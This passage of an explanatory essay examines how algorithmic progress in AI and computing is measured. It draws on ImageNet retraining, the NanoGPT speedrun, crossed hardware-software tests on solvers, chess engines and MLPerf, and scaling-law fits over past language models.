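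The choice of tasks is harder to defend. Hernandez and Brown say that every task they measured had received heavy investment and that researchers generally agreed it had seen large progress. A search limited to such tasks will find fast progress. Grace had warned of this in a 2013 survey of older fields such as chess and Go, which found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. She advised treating even those estimates as optimistic.

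Algorithmic gains vary widely between tasks. Programs for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization problem common in industry, became about 500,000 times faster on fixed hardware over roughly two decades, compared with a speedup of about 1,500 times from Moore's Law. The head of a company that sells such programs designed the benchmark and did the analysis. The 44× figure comes from a sample of heavily funded AI tasks, so it cannot be used as an average for AI in general. This selection matters less for forecasting the cost of other heavily funded AI capabilities.

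The baseline could be off in either direction. AlexNet had reached 78.8% by epoch 62, and its last 28 epochs added only 0.3 percentage points. If the original run had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30×. But the measured gain could also be too small, because only AlexNet was heavily optimized for its level of accuracy, while designers had tuned the newer networks for much higher scores. The re-implementation also probably started from better initial parameter values than the 2012 original, which would make the baseline too strong. The net effect of these biases is unknown, but even a 30× gain in seven years means the compute needed halved every 17 months, well ahead of an 11-fold hardware gain.

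The halving time was almost unchanged, at 17 months, when the target was raised from 79.1% to ResNet-50's 92.9%, which EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs to reach. This addresses the objection that 79.1% was an easy target by 2019, when good networks scored above 90%. Hernandez and Brown had expected the halving time to depend more on the target and were surprised. However, two targets on one dataset are a weak check, and later vision work found that the rate of progress depends on the threshold.

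Finally, the method can't measure progress made before the old result existed, such as the advances that made AlexNet possible in 2012. Hernandez and Brown believe this progress was larger than what they measured, and suggest that scaling up a 2013 game-playing method to AlphaGo's strength could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute. They were therefore unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more to the largest experiments, despite the 44-fold gain from algorithms and the 11-fold gain from hardware. The omission doesn't matter when the question is how fast an existing capability gets cheaper.

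The count also covers only the final training run. Researchers found EfficientNet's design partly through an automated search over many candidate networks, and the 44× figure excludes the compute used for that search.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Hernandez and Brown's method fixes the result and counts the operations needed to reach it. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, fixes both the result and the machine, and measures time instead. Entrants train a small language model on eight H100s until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text held back from training. FineWeb is a large collection of web pages. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, took the target from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Karpathy's program took 45 minutes to reach it.

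Entrants may not change the stream of training text, and they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The rules allow almost everything else. Because newer chips and better data cannot affect the time, the contest is an unusually clean record of improvements in method.

METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, analysed the first 77 records in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR used Anthropic's Claude to help sort the records by where each idea came from:

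- imported ideas, taken directly from a paper or software library, gave 6.7×
- adapted ideas, which changed existing work substantially, gave 3.0×
- ideas invented in the speedrun gave 1.6×

The three factors multiply to the total, apart from rounding. On a log scale, imported ideas account for more than half of the speedup and invented ones for about a seventh. Sorting the gains into these categories takes judgement, but the split is probably roughly right, because the largest early gains came from techniques that were already well known.

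The most important invention was Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that turns measured errors into parameter adjustments. It cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a factor of 1.26, so all the other inventions together gave only a factor of about 1.27. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted Muon.

### How catching up inflates the rate

A 31-fold speedup in 22 months means that training time halved every 4.4 months, a 6.5-fold speedup per year. This rate overstates how fast algorithms improve, because Karpathy's program followed a 2019 design. The early contributors mostly added improvements that other researchers had worked out since then, so a few months of the contest covered several years of progress.

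Jordan's record table shows that progress slowed sharply after January 2025. The record time fell 15-fold, from 45 minutes to 2.99, in the less than eight months before then, but only 2.1-fold over the next fourteen months, or about 1.9× a year. The later progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months.

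The labour cost of each speedup changed just as much. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each 1% speedup had cost about $200 of contributors' time before record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. The first 14-fold speedup took roughly $50,000 of labour, and the next 2.3-fold speedup about $200,000. The early gains cost less because most of the research behind them had been done and paid for elsewhere. These dollar figures are very uncertain because they are based on interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about how long each change took.

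Any new contest is likely to show the same burst of early gains. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a contest of the same design for models that work on tables of data, where the best entry is already 81 times faster than the baseline. A gain that large probably comes more from fixing inefficiencies in the starting program than from progress in the field.

Some recent records have improved the time by less than a second. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reports that a student team cut the time by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds, in May 2026 after dozens of failed experiments. The latest record found is 77.34 seconds in June, down from 79.7. Wang (2026) credits it to the company Recursive, though the source is only a social-media post.

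Improvements of less than a second are hard to measure because times vary between runs and between machines. The organizers therefore time the old and new programs under the same conditions and subtract the difference from the official record. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the old program took 86.74 seconds on the entrant's machine. The new program took 86.22 seconds on that machine, so the official record fell by 0.52 seconds to 85.58. Each official time thus depends on a long series of measured differences, and rerunning the program may not reproduce it. When METR had six AI systems try to beat the record, the apparent gains of two of them disappeared on retesting.

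### What a clock measures that an operation count misses

Timing a run captures every speedup, whether it comes from fewer operations or from faster kernels, less precise arithmetic, quicker communication between chips or more efficient data loading. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) sorts the early records by type. Among them, upgrading PyTorch cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes, and switching to 16-bit numbers for the model's intermediate results cut it from 8.2 to 7.8. An operation count would show almost no gain from either change.

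Timing a run also lets contestants shorten it by doing more work before the clock starts. Preparing the program to run takes about five minutes, which the contest does not time. Jordan eventually banned one setting because it saved around three seconds of timed running but added about 25 minutes of untimed preparation.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examined how much of the speedup an operation count would have missed. He used AI tools to estimate the operations and training tokens for each record from the published logs. The estimated operations fell almost as fast as the time did, so everything else contributed only about 1.1× to the speedup over the whole contest. Jordan's token counts show a similar pattern. By early 2025 the model needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction, while the time had fallen 15-fold.

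The 1.1× is a net figure, however. The PyTorch upgrade and the 16-bit change alone multiply to about 1.15×, so unless the estimates are off, other changes must have made the chips somewhat less efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about large developers. They have to work constantly to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and training spreads over more of them, but if utilization stays level, that work appears as zero progress in the yearly figures.

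Karpathy's starting program was already well optimized, so there may have been more to gain from software before 2024. Gundlach tried to estimate that gain from the largest version of GPT-2, which cost $43,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019 and which Karpathy matched for $672 in 2024. He attributed about 10× of the fall to cheaper hardware and 3× to fewer operations, which left about 2.25× for better use of the chips. But he took the H100's speed to be 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is Nvidia's 16-bit figure with sparsity, a feature ordinary training does not use. With the figure without sparsity, the hardware gain halves and the gain from better use of the chips doubles to about 4.5×. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

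Other estimates of progress since 2019 look much larger, partly because they measure different things. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that matching GPT-2 now costs about $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5× a year. That fall in dollar cost includes the effect of cheaper hardware. The H100s in the calculation cost about $3 an hour each and deliver roughly 6.3 times as much peak speed per dollar as the 2019 chips. Dividing out that gain leaves about 94× for everything else, or 1.9× a year.

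METR writes in its July paper that the compute needed for a GPT-2-level model has fallen around 700-fold since 2019. Its April analysis describes what appears to be the same estimate, by Parker Whitfill, as a 707-fold speedup in time on fixed hardware. METR puts the fall in operations at 1.6 to 1.7× a year on both Whitfill's and Gundlach's estimates, which compounds to only 27- to 41-fold over seven years. If the 707-fold figure measures time, the remaining factor of about 17 to 26 would have to come from faster execution and other causes, far more than the 2.25× or even 4.5× in the GPT-2 cost comparison. How much software had sped up training before 2024 remains very uncertain.

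Gundlach's figure for the operations alone is 1.61× a year. He spreads the contest's gains over the seven years since 2019 rather than the contest's own 22 months, which is sensible because some of those gains came from catching up with earlier progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which he co-wrote, had found a similar rate of 1.58× a year for models of about this size. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, and the two studies disagree over the years they share, 2019 to 2023. The earlier study's experiments imply a total gain of 2.85× for that period, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Some of the speedrun's tricks may also work only on small models.

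Neither the speedrun nor the ImageNet experiment measures gains from better training data, because both keep the data fixed. Gundlach estimates that better data and better use of it would cut the compute needed by another factor of about 10 since 2019, which would raise the yearly rate from 1.6× to about 2.2×. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text, and because the comparison uses a single test, in which the model chooses how a passage continues. With hardware improving at 1.3× a year, including data would raise the algorithmic share of the fall in training cost from 64% to 75%.

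## Running old and new software on old and new machines

The cost identity multiplies a software gain by a hardware gain, which assumes each would have been the same size without the other. Researchers can check this by timing old and new software on both an old and a new machine. The speedrun's records all come from the H100, so they don't show how much the same programs would have gained on an older chip.

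### The crossed test

Suppose one task takes the following times (the numbers are invented):

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds |
| New software | 50 seconds | 2 seconds |

With the old software, the new machine is 10 times faster. On the old machine, the new software is 20 times faster. If the two gains were independent, the new software on the new machine would be 200 times faster than the original pairing and take 5 seconds. It takes 2, so there is a further factor of 2.5, called the interaction. With *T* for time, and the software named before the machine, the interaction is

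$$I = \frac{T_{\text{old,new}} \times T_{\text{new,old}}}{T_{\text{old,old}} \times T_{\text{new,new}}} = \frac{100 \times 50}{1{,}000 \times 2} = 2.5$$

An interaction above 1 means that the new software and the new machine together give a larger gain than the product of their separate gains, for instance because the software uses circuits that the old machine lacks. If the interaction is below 1, the combined gain is smaller than that product because the two improvements partly do the same job. Logarithms give a single figure for software's share of the total gain only when the interaction is exactly 1. In this example, software accounts for 48% of the 500-fold gain if its effect is measured on the old machine and 63% if it is measured on the new one.

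Multiplying each time in the table by the machine's hourly price converts it to a cost. If the new machine costs twice as much per hour, the hardware factor falls from 10 to 5. The software factors and the interaction stay the same because the price cancels out.

### Optimization solvers

In a 2010 report to the US president, his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology made the much-repeated claim that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had vastly exceeded those from faster processors. Its example, from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel, was a production-planning problem solved by linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when all costs and limits are proportional to the quantities involved. *big problems with big iron* (2011) quotes him as saying that the problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold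 speedup. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) attributes 1,000× of this to processors and 43,000× to algorithms, so algorithms account for 61% of the speedup on a log scale.

The processor figure is plausible, since the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) also found that the arithmetic speed of ordinary processors rose roughly 1,000-fold between 1988 and 2004. But the 82 years must be an estimate, because nobody could have run the program for that long. Splitting the total speedup into two factors also ignores any interaction between hardware and algorithms, and the comparison covers only one problem.

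In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues measured three of the four combinations, using hundreds of linear and mixed-integer programs (in mixed-integer programs, some quantities must be whole numbers). For each problem, they compared the fastest of several solvers from around 2001 with the fastest of several from around 2020, all on a modern desktop computer. The new solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones. In a separate test, one old solver ran about 20 times faster on the modern machine than on a Pentium III. The total gain was therefore about 180× for linear programs, with a software share of 42%, and about 1,000× for mixed-integer programs, with a software share of 57%.

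On a log scale, progress in algorithms was 73% as large as progress in hardware for linear programs and 131% as large for mixed-integer ones. The range in Grace's 2013 survey of six domains, including factoring and logic solvers, was 50 to 100%, which covers only the linear-programming figure.

The fourth combination is missing because current solvers will not run on the old 32-bit computer. The hardware and software gains probably interacted, because the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores, while most of the old code could use only one. Extra cores are a hardware improvement, but comparing the machines with old software doesn't measure their value, which is counted in the software factor instead. This helps explain why the hardware factor was only 20, when a doubling every two years would have given about 1,000 over two decades.

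Better algorithms can also reduce the benefit of extra cores. A mixed-integer solver usually splits a problem into many smaller ones. Extra cores let it work on more of these at once, whereas better algorithms aim to avoid creating them. On the Pentium III, an old solver needed 28,354 subproblems and more than 32 hours to solve one problem. A new solver on the modern machine solved it in 2.67 seconds without splitting it, and extra cores add nothing on a problem like that. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms no longer reinforce each other as they once did.

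The 50-fold figure covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. Of 240 problems in a newer collection, the old solvers failed on 149 even on the modern machine, while the new solvers typically took under two minutes. The speedup on this collection depends on how long a failed run is assumed to have taken. If failed runs are counted at the time limit, the speedup is 37× with a one-hour limit and 335× with a 24-hour limit. If they are counted at ten times the 24-hour limit, it is 1,647×. Koch and colleagues sensibly report the failures separately. In the 21-year solver record that Hernandez and Brown cited, a cap on search time probably made the older programs look faster than they were for the same reason.

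Other biases favour the new solvers. Developers tune their products on these public test problems, and at least one author worked for Fair Isaac, which sells one of the solvers.

### Logic solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested old and new satisfiability (SAT) solvers on both old and new computers. These programs look for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The researchers borrowed old computers from friends and colleagues and searched for old solvers, some of which survived only in private collections. They ran three old and three new solvers on a Pentium III from 1999 and on a server bought in 2019, giving each solver the same 200 problems and 15 minutes per problem. The table gives the total solved by each group of three solvers, out of a possible 600.

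| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 158 | 240 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 281 | 573 |

The new machine alone adds 82 solved problems and the new software alone adds 123, but together they add 415. About half of the improvement therefore appears only when the new software runs on the new machine.

Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware. New software on the old machine beats old software on the new machine only narrowly, by 281 to 240. If each group gets credit for every problem that any of its three solvers solved, the two tie at 124. The counts also can't be converted into cost factors, because a problem that needs 16 minutes counts the same as one that needs a century.

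The interaction arises because some solvers gained much more from the new machine than others. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new machine, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the 93 that siege, a solver from 2003, solved on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation for MapleSat19's drop, but suspected that heavy tuning to modern hardware was partly responsible. Among the old solvers, siege went from 37 problems on the old machine to 93 on the new one, while Grasp, from 1996, went only from 73 to 76. A crossed test with Grasp alone would therefore have suggested that twenty years of hardware progress made almost no difference.

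### Chess engines

Chess has a long record and a common scale, the Elo rating, on which a player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the points. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, a leading modern engine, would play on old computers. He limited the number of positions it could examine per game and concluded that on a 1994 home computer it would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke used speeds measured on old processors and revised the home computer's date from 1994 to 1997. The PC programs of the time reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so the newer software was worth about a decade of hardware progress.

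These experiments simulated old machines but gave them more memory than the real ones had. Memory matters even more for engines built on neural networks. Which software is better can also depend on the machine. Neural-network engines can beat classical ones on modern hardware, but Hippke found that on a 1990s processor one of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play equally well.

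Hippke also tried the opposite combination, an old engine on a new machine. His first attempt failed because Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, so the results couldn't show how much weaker it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) instead compares versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, while processors costing under $1,000 had become about 8 times faster. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware, so software accounts for about 63% of the doublings.

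Hippke credits hardware with 30 to 50% of the progress in Elo points, but his calculation looks wrong. The old version gained 189 points when given 8 times more computation, and he divides this by the rating gap between the old and new versions, which is 379 or 631 points depending on the rating list. Those ratings presumably compare the versions on equal hardware. If so, the gap excludes the gain from hardware, and total progress is the gap plus 189 points. Hardware's share is then 23 to 33%.

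Elo points are a poor unit for dividing progress between hardware and software. When Hippke repeatedly halved the computation available to Stockfish 8, the first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the last by 335. Hardware therefore looks far more important among weak players than among strong ones.

Measuring in computation removes this problem, but newer engines are also partly adapted to bigger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, by AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021), proposes two matches to isolate this effect. The first runs the old engine on its own era's hardware and measures how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much computation the old engine needs to beat it. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs only 1% of the old hardware's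 computation, a 100-fold gain, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware's. The extra factor of 100 comes from adaptation to bigger computers, and researchers could not have used it before those computers existed.

### Why problem size changes the answer

Solvers and chess engines are only a few cases, and people study them partly because they improved so much. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked for a fairer sample in 57 textbooks. They found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. They compared the first method in each family with each later improvement by how the worst-case number of operations grows with the size of the problem, *n*, without running any programs.

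A simple way to sort a list of *n* items takes a number of operations roughly proportional to *n*², and a better way takes roughly *n* log *n*. The better way reduces the number of operations by a factor of about 100 for a thousand items and about 33 million for a billion items. The improvement from the same invention therefore depends on how much data the user has.

Sherry and Thompson compared the average yearly improvement in 110 of these families with the growth in processor speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017:

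| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only when the problem size reached about a trillion. Nearly half the families hardly improved at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because a later method made an impractically slow calculation feasible. These averages also don't show that algorithms improve in rare, large jumps, whereas hardware improved fairly smoothly.

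These results make the presidential advisers' claim look too broad and suggest that the better-studied fields are unusual. Ho and colleagues reviewed estimates from several domains and found that algorithmic progress was often equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years, or 41 to 100% a year. The median textbook algorithm family improved more slowly than that, even on problems with a billion items.

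The formulas used to count operations on paper leave out constant multipliers, and some methods for multiplying large matrices have such large constants that nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson checked the 65% of algorithm families for which they could reconstruct the constants and found that the constants had little effect on average. A more serious limitation for AI is that their sample includes only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. Training a neural network gives no such guarantee, so the sample offers little direct evidence for their suggestion that algorithms have been especially important in machine learning because its datasets are so large.

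Better algorithms also reduce computation more as hardware improves, because faster machines lead people to attempt bigger problems, on which a better algorithm helps more. Something similar may happen in language models, where the gain from some methods grows with the size of the training run.

### Repeated benchmarks of AI training

For AI, the closest equivalent to testing old and new software on old and new machines is MLPerf Training, a series of benchmarks organized by the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies train a specified model to a specified quality and report the time, and they can submit new results in every round. When a later result uses the same number of the same chips, any improvement comes from software.

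Nvidia reports that software alone made a single server with H100 chips up to 17% faster in its first six months, and that a group of 512 H100s became 27% faster in the year to June 2024. In VentureBeat's *MLPerf 4.0 training results show up to 80 in AI performance gains*, Nvidia's Salvator puts the gains over a chip's whole life higher, at 2 to 2.5 times.

These figures cover a narrower kind of software progress than the solver studies do. The techniques Salvator lists for the H100 include faster kernels, 8-bit arithmetic and letting chips communicate while they calculate. They speed up the same training run, and most of them belong in the utilization term of the cost formula. Because the benchmark fixes the model, the figures would mostly leave out a method that reaches the same quality with far fewer operations.

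Comparisons between chips mix software gains with hardware gains. When the H100 first appeared in MLPerf in late 2022, Nvidia reported that it was up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, had been in its first results, but only up to 2.6 times as fast as the A100 in its latest results. The ratio of these figures suggests that software had made the A100 about 2.6 times faster in the meantime, which fits Salvator's statement in VentureBeat's *Nvidia and Intel show machine learning performance gains on latest MLPerf training* that software had more than doubled its performance. Comparing only the two chips' first results would therefore have attributed the whole gain to hardware, when about half of it, on a log scale, came from software. The estimate is rough because both figures are best cases and may come from different tests.

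These results cover three of the four combinations. The missing one is the H100 running the A100's original software, which would not have used the H100's new features. Software for the H100 was still immature in 2022. In the next round, six months later, the H100's lead over those same A100 results had grown to as much as 3.1 times. A hardware factor measured at a chip's launch can therefore be too low.

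The fastest times in each round also reflect how many chips the entrants used. In the late-2025 round, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, in 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell chips. That was 2.7 times faster than the best Blackwell result in the previous round, but performance per chip rose by only 42%. Part of that 42% came from switching to a 4-bit number format, which needs circuits that older chips lack.

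Comparisons over long periods are difficult because the tests change, and each replacement ends one series of results and starts another. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) reports that the v5.1 round replaced BERT, an older language model, with a small Llama model.

### Why large models rarely get a full crossed test

Old machines often can't hold new models. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, while Nvidia's P100 from 2016 has 16 gigabytes of memory. Just storing the model would take 51 of these chips, and training it would take several times as many. Going by peak speeds, P100s would also need nearly four years to do what the same number of H100s could do in a month.

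Running old software on new machines is expensive too. If an old training method needs a thousand times more compute to match a new model, confirming this means paying for a run a thousand times larger than the new model's, so researchers usually extrapolate from small runs instead.

Even a developer willing to pay would have to decide what counts as the same software. A program written for 4-bit arithmetic has to be rewritten for a chip that doesn't support it, and the new version may perform badly only because nobody has tuned it. Small models avoid most of these difficulties. For example, rerunning the speedrun's records on A100s would show how much of their gain depends on the H100.

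### When a single percentage means nothing

Suppose a new training method relies on 4-bit arithmetic, and training the same model takes the following times (also invented):

| | Old chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 days | 50 days |
| New method | 80 days | 2 days |

The total gain is 50×. The new chips alone give 2×, the new method alone gives 1.25×, and their interaction gives a further 20×. On a log scale, the method accounts for 6% of the total gain when measured on the old chips and 82% when measured on the new chips, where it cuts 50 days to 2. Both figures are correct. An analyst could split the interaction equally between the chips and the method and report 44%, but that figure would reflect the choice of an equal split rather than the measurements.

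The two possible shares differ by the absolute value of ln *I* ÷ ln(total gain). In the first example they differed by 15 percentage points, so "roughly half" was still a useful summary. Here they differ by 77 points. A single percentage isn't informative when the interaction is as large as the separate gains, and it is undefined if the new method can't run on the old chips at all.

In such a case it is better to report all four training times, because different people need different ones. Adopting the new method cuts training time by 20% for a laboratory that keeps its old chips and by 96% for one that already owns the new chips.

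## Estimating algorithmic progress from records of past models

Analysts can use past training runs to estimate algorithmic progress in the largest models, for which retraining and crossed tests are too expensive. They collect each model's date, training compute and score on a common test, then fit an equation in which effective compute grows over time.

Researchers can estimate the effect of compute by comparing models from the same year that used different amounts of it, and the effect of newer methods by comparing models from different years that used the same amount. Suppose that in any one year, ten times more compute raises a score by two points, and that over two years the score at a fixed amount of compute rises by one point. Two years of better methods then had the same effect as half of a tenfold increase in compute on a log scale, which means multiplying compute by about 3.2, or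 by about 1.8 each year. Real records contain few such closely matched models, so researchers fit one equation to all the models at once.

### Adding time to the scaling law

Ho and colleagues start from the scaling law that splits a language model's loss into a fixed floor, an error due to limited size and an error due to limited data. They assume that better methods make a network behave as if it were larger and had more training data, and that both effects grow exponentially. With *t* as the number of years since a reference date, the effective size and effective data are

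$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N t}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D t}$$

Putting these into the scaling law in place of *N* and *D* gives

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\, e^{-\alpha g_N t} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\, e^{-\beta g_D t}$$

Each error term now shrinks for two reasons. It shrinks when a developer uses a larger network or more data, at a speed set by the exponents α and β, and it shrinks with the date even if the developer changes neither. The fit estimates the exponents and the two date terms, α*g*<sub>N</sub> and β*g*<sub>D</sub>. Dividing each date term by its exponent gives the rate of progress. Because training compute is roughly 6*ND*, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the halving time in months is

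$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{g_N + g_D}$$

In the version that Ho and colleagues preferred, the size exponent is 0.068 and its date term is 0.004, so *g*<sub>N</sub> is about 0.06. The data exponent is 0.040 and its date term is 0.036, so *g*<sub>D</sub> is 0.90. The sum is 0.96, which gives a halving time of 8.7 months. (The published figure of 8.4 months is a median over many resampled versions of the data.)

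Dividing by the data exponent makes the estimated rate sensitive to small changes in that exponent. If the exponent were 0.062, the top of its confidence interval, the same date term would give a rate of 0.58 instead of 0.90. The split between size and data is even less reliable. When one date term comes out higher in a resample, the other comes out lower, so neither differs significantly from zero and only the combined rate is reasonably stable.

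### Results for language models

Ho and colleagues gathered records of over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The scores measure how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Records for 231 models, dated 2012 to 2023, were complete enough to use. The main analysis includes at most three models from any one paper, which excludes about 50 of the 231.

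The researchers compared about 90 versions of the equation by repeatedly leaving out one model, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the missing score. The version they chose drops the floor *E*, which could not be estimated precisely from the data. It explains about 91% of the variation in the left-out scores. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

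The study also includes a simpler check, which tracks the compute used by successive models that matched one older model. The halving time was 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The 8.4-month estimate falls within this range, but each of the three values is based on only a few models.

Extrapolating the rate over nine years greatly increases the uncertainty. The 22,000-fold total for 2014 to 2023 corresponds to a halving every 7.5 months. A halving time of 8.4 months would give a total of about 7,400-fold, and the ends of its confidence interval would give 190-fold and 17 million-fold.

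Some of the measured progress may also come from models that read longer passages before each prediction. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction in loss from longer passages could be 10 to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues also asked how much of the improvement in prediction came from better algorithms and how much from more parameters and data. As with savings in dollars, the answer depends on which change the analyst applies first, so they used Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. Algorithms accounted for about 25% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-2, but only 7% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Across all the pairs of models they compared, algorithms contributed 5 to 40% and greater scale 60 to 95%.

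Epoch AI links the declining share of progress due to algorithms to the faster growth of compute from about 2018. This explanation fits the data better than a slowdown in research, because the estimated halving time did not lengthen after that date. But much of the extra compute came from bigger budgets, so these shares don't show that hardware cut the cost of a given result faster than algorithms did.

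### The earlier fit for image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had developed this approach on the published results of ImageNet networks. Their equation is, in essence,

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D)$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *C* rises with the logarithm of training compute and with the date, and *D* rises with the logarithm of the number of training images and with the date. Because the two parts multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. They found a halving time of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

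The two date terms separate methods that save compute from methods that save data. Nearly all the progress came from saving compute, which explained four to eleven times as much of the improvement in accuracy as saving data did. The data-saving rate was not distinguishable from zero. The language-model fit puts most of its gain in the data term, but this does not necessarily conflict with the other result, because its equation treats compute as the product of model size and data, so a method that needs less data also saves compute. Ho has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from data to size.

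Erdil and Besiroglu also object to measuring progress by retraining networks to one fixed accuracy, as Hernandez and Brown did. A harder target makes algorithms look more important, because old networks could soon have reached an easy target with more compute but might never reach a hard one with any amount. In their calculations, the halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60% top-1 accuracy (where only the network's first guess counts), 5.4 months for 84%, and about three weeks for 88%. Most of this tenfold range comes from the step between 84% and 88%, close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved.

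They believe the low target partly explains why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress, with a halving time of 16 months. They also argue that retraining old networks with current software hides some progress, because the old networks then benefit from faster code. This explanation is weaker, since faster code does not change the number of operations. It affects the estimate only for models whose compute the analyst infers from training time, because a shorter run then seems to have used less compute.

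Estimates based on many benchmarks have largely replaced these two fits, which only cover models up to 2022 and 2023. The fits also measure progress in image classification and next-word prediction, whereas developers now care more about tasks such as programming and mathematics.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 with Ho as lead author, joins 38 of them. It gives each model *m* a capability *C*<sub>m</sub>, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*<sub>b</sub> and a slope *s*<sub>b</sub>, and assumes that

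$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model 2.2 units above the difficulty scores 90%, and one 2.2 units below scores 10%.

Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through models that were tested on several. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a middle model scores 90%. On a hard benchmark, the middle model scores 10% and a new model scores 50%. If both slopes are 1, the middle model is 2.2 units above the old one and the new model is 2.2 units above the middle one, so the old and new models are 4.4 units apart. The actual fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks, and leaves out any model tested on fewer than four benchmarks.

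One number can't fully describe a model. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. But on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain about 81% of the variation.

To get from capability to algorithmic progress, the study assumes that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

where *F*<sub>m</sub> is the model's training compute, *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b*<sub>m</sub> is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Estimating *k* from all the models together would mix the effect of compute with that of newer methods. The researchers instead estimate it within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation includes several sizes trained by the same recipe, so the differences within it should reflect compute alone.

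The average *k* is 0.168. Among models that were the most capable at their release, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The training compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6\times \text{ a year}$$

This figure is very sensitive to *k*, which sits in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 models alone give a *k* of 0.20 and a fall of 4× a year. The Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20×. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it. Other ways of analysing the same records give different answers again:

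| Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from the Llama models, rate from the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
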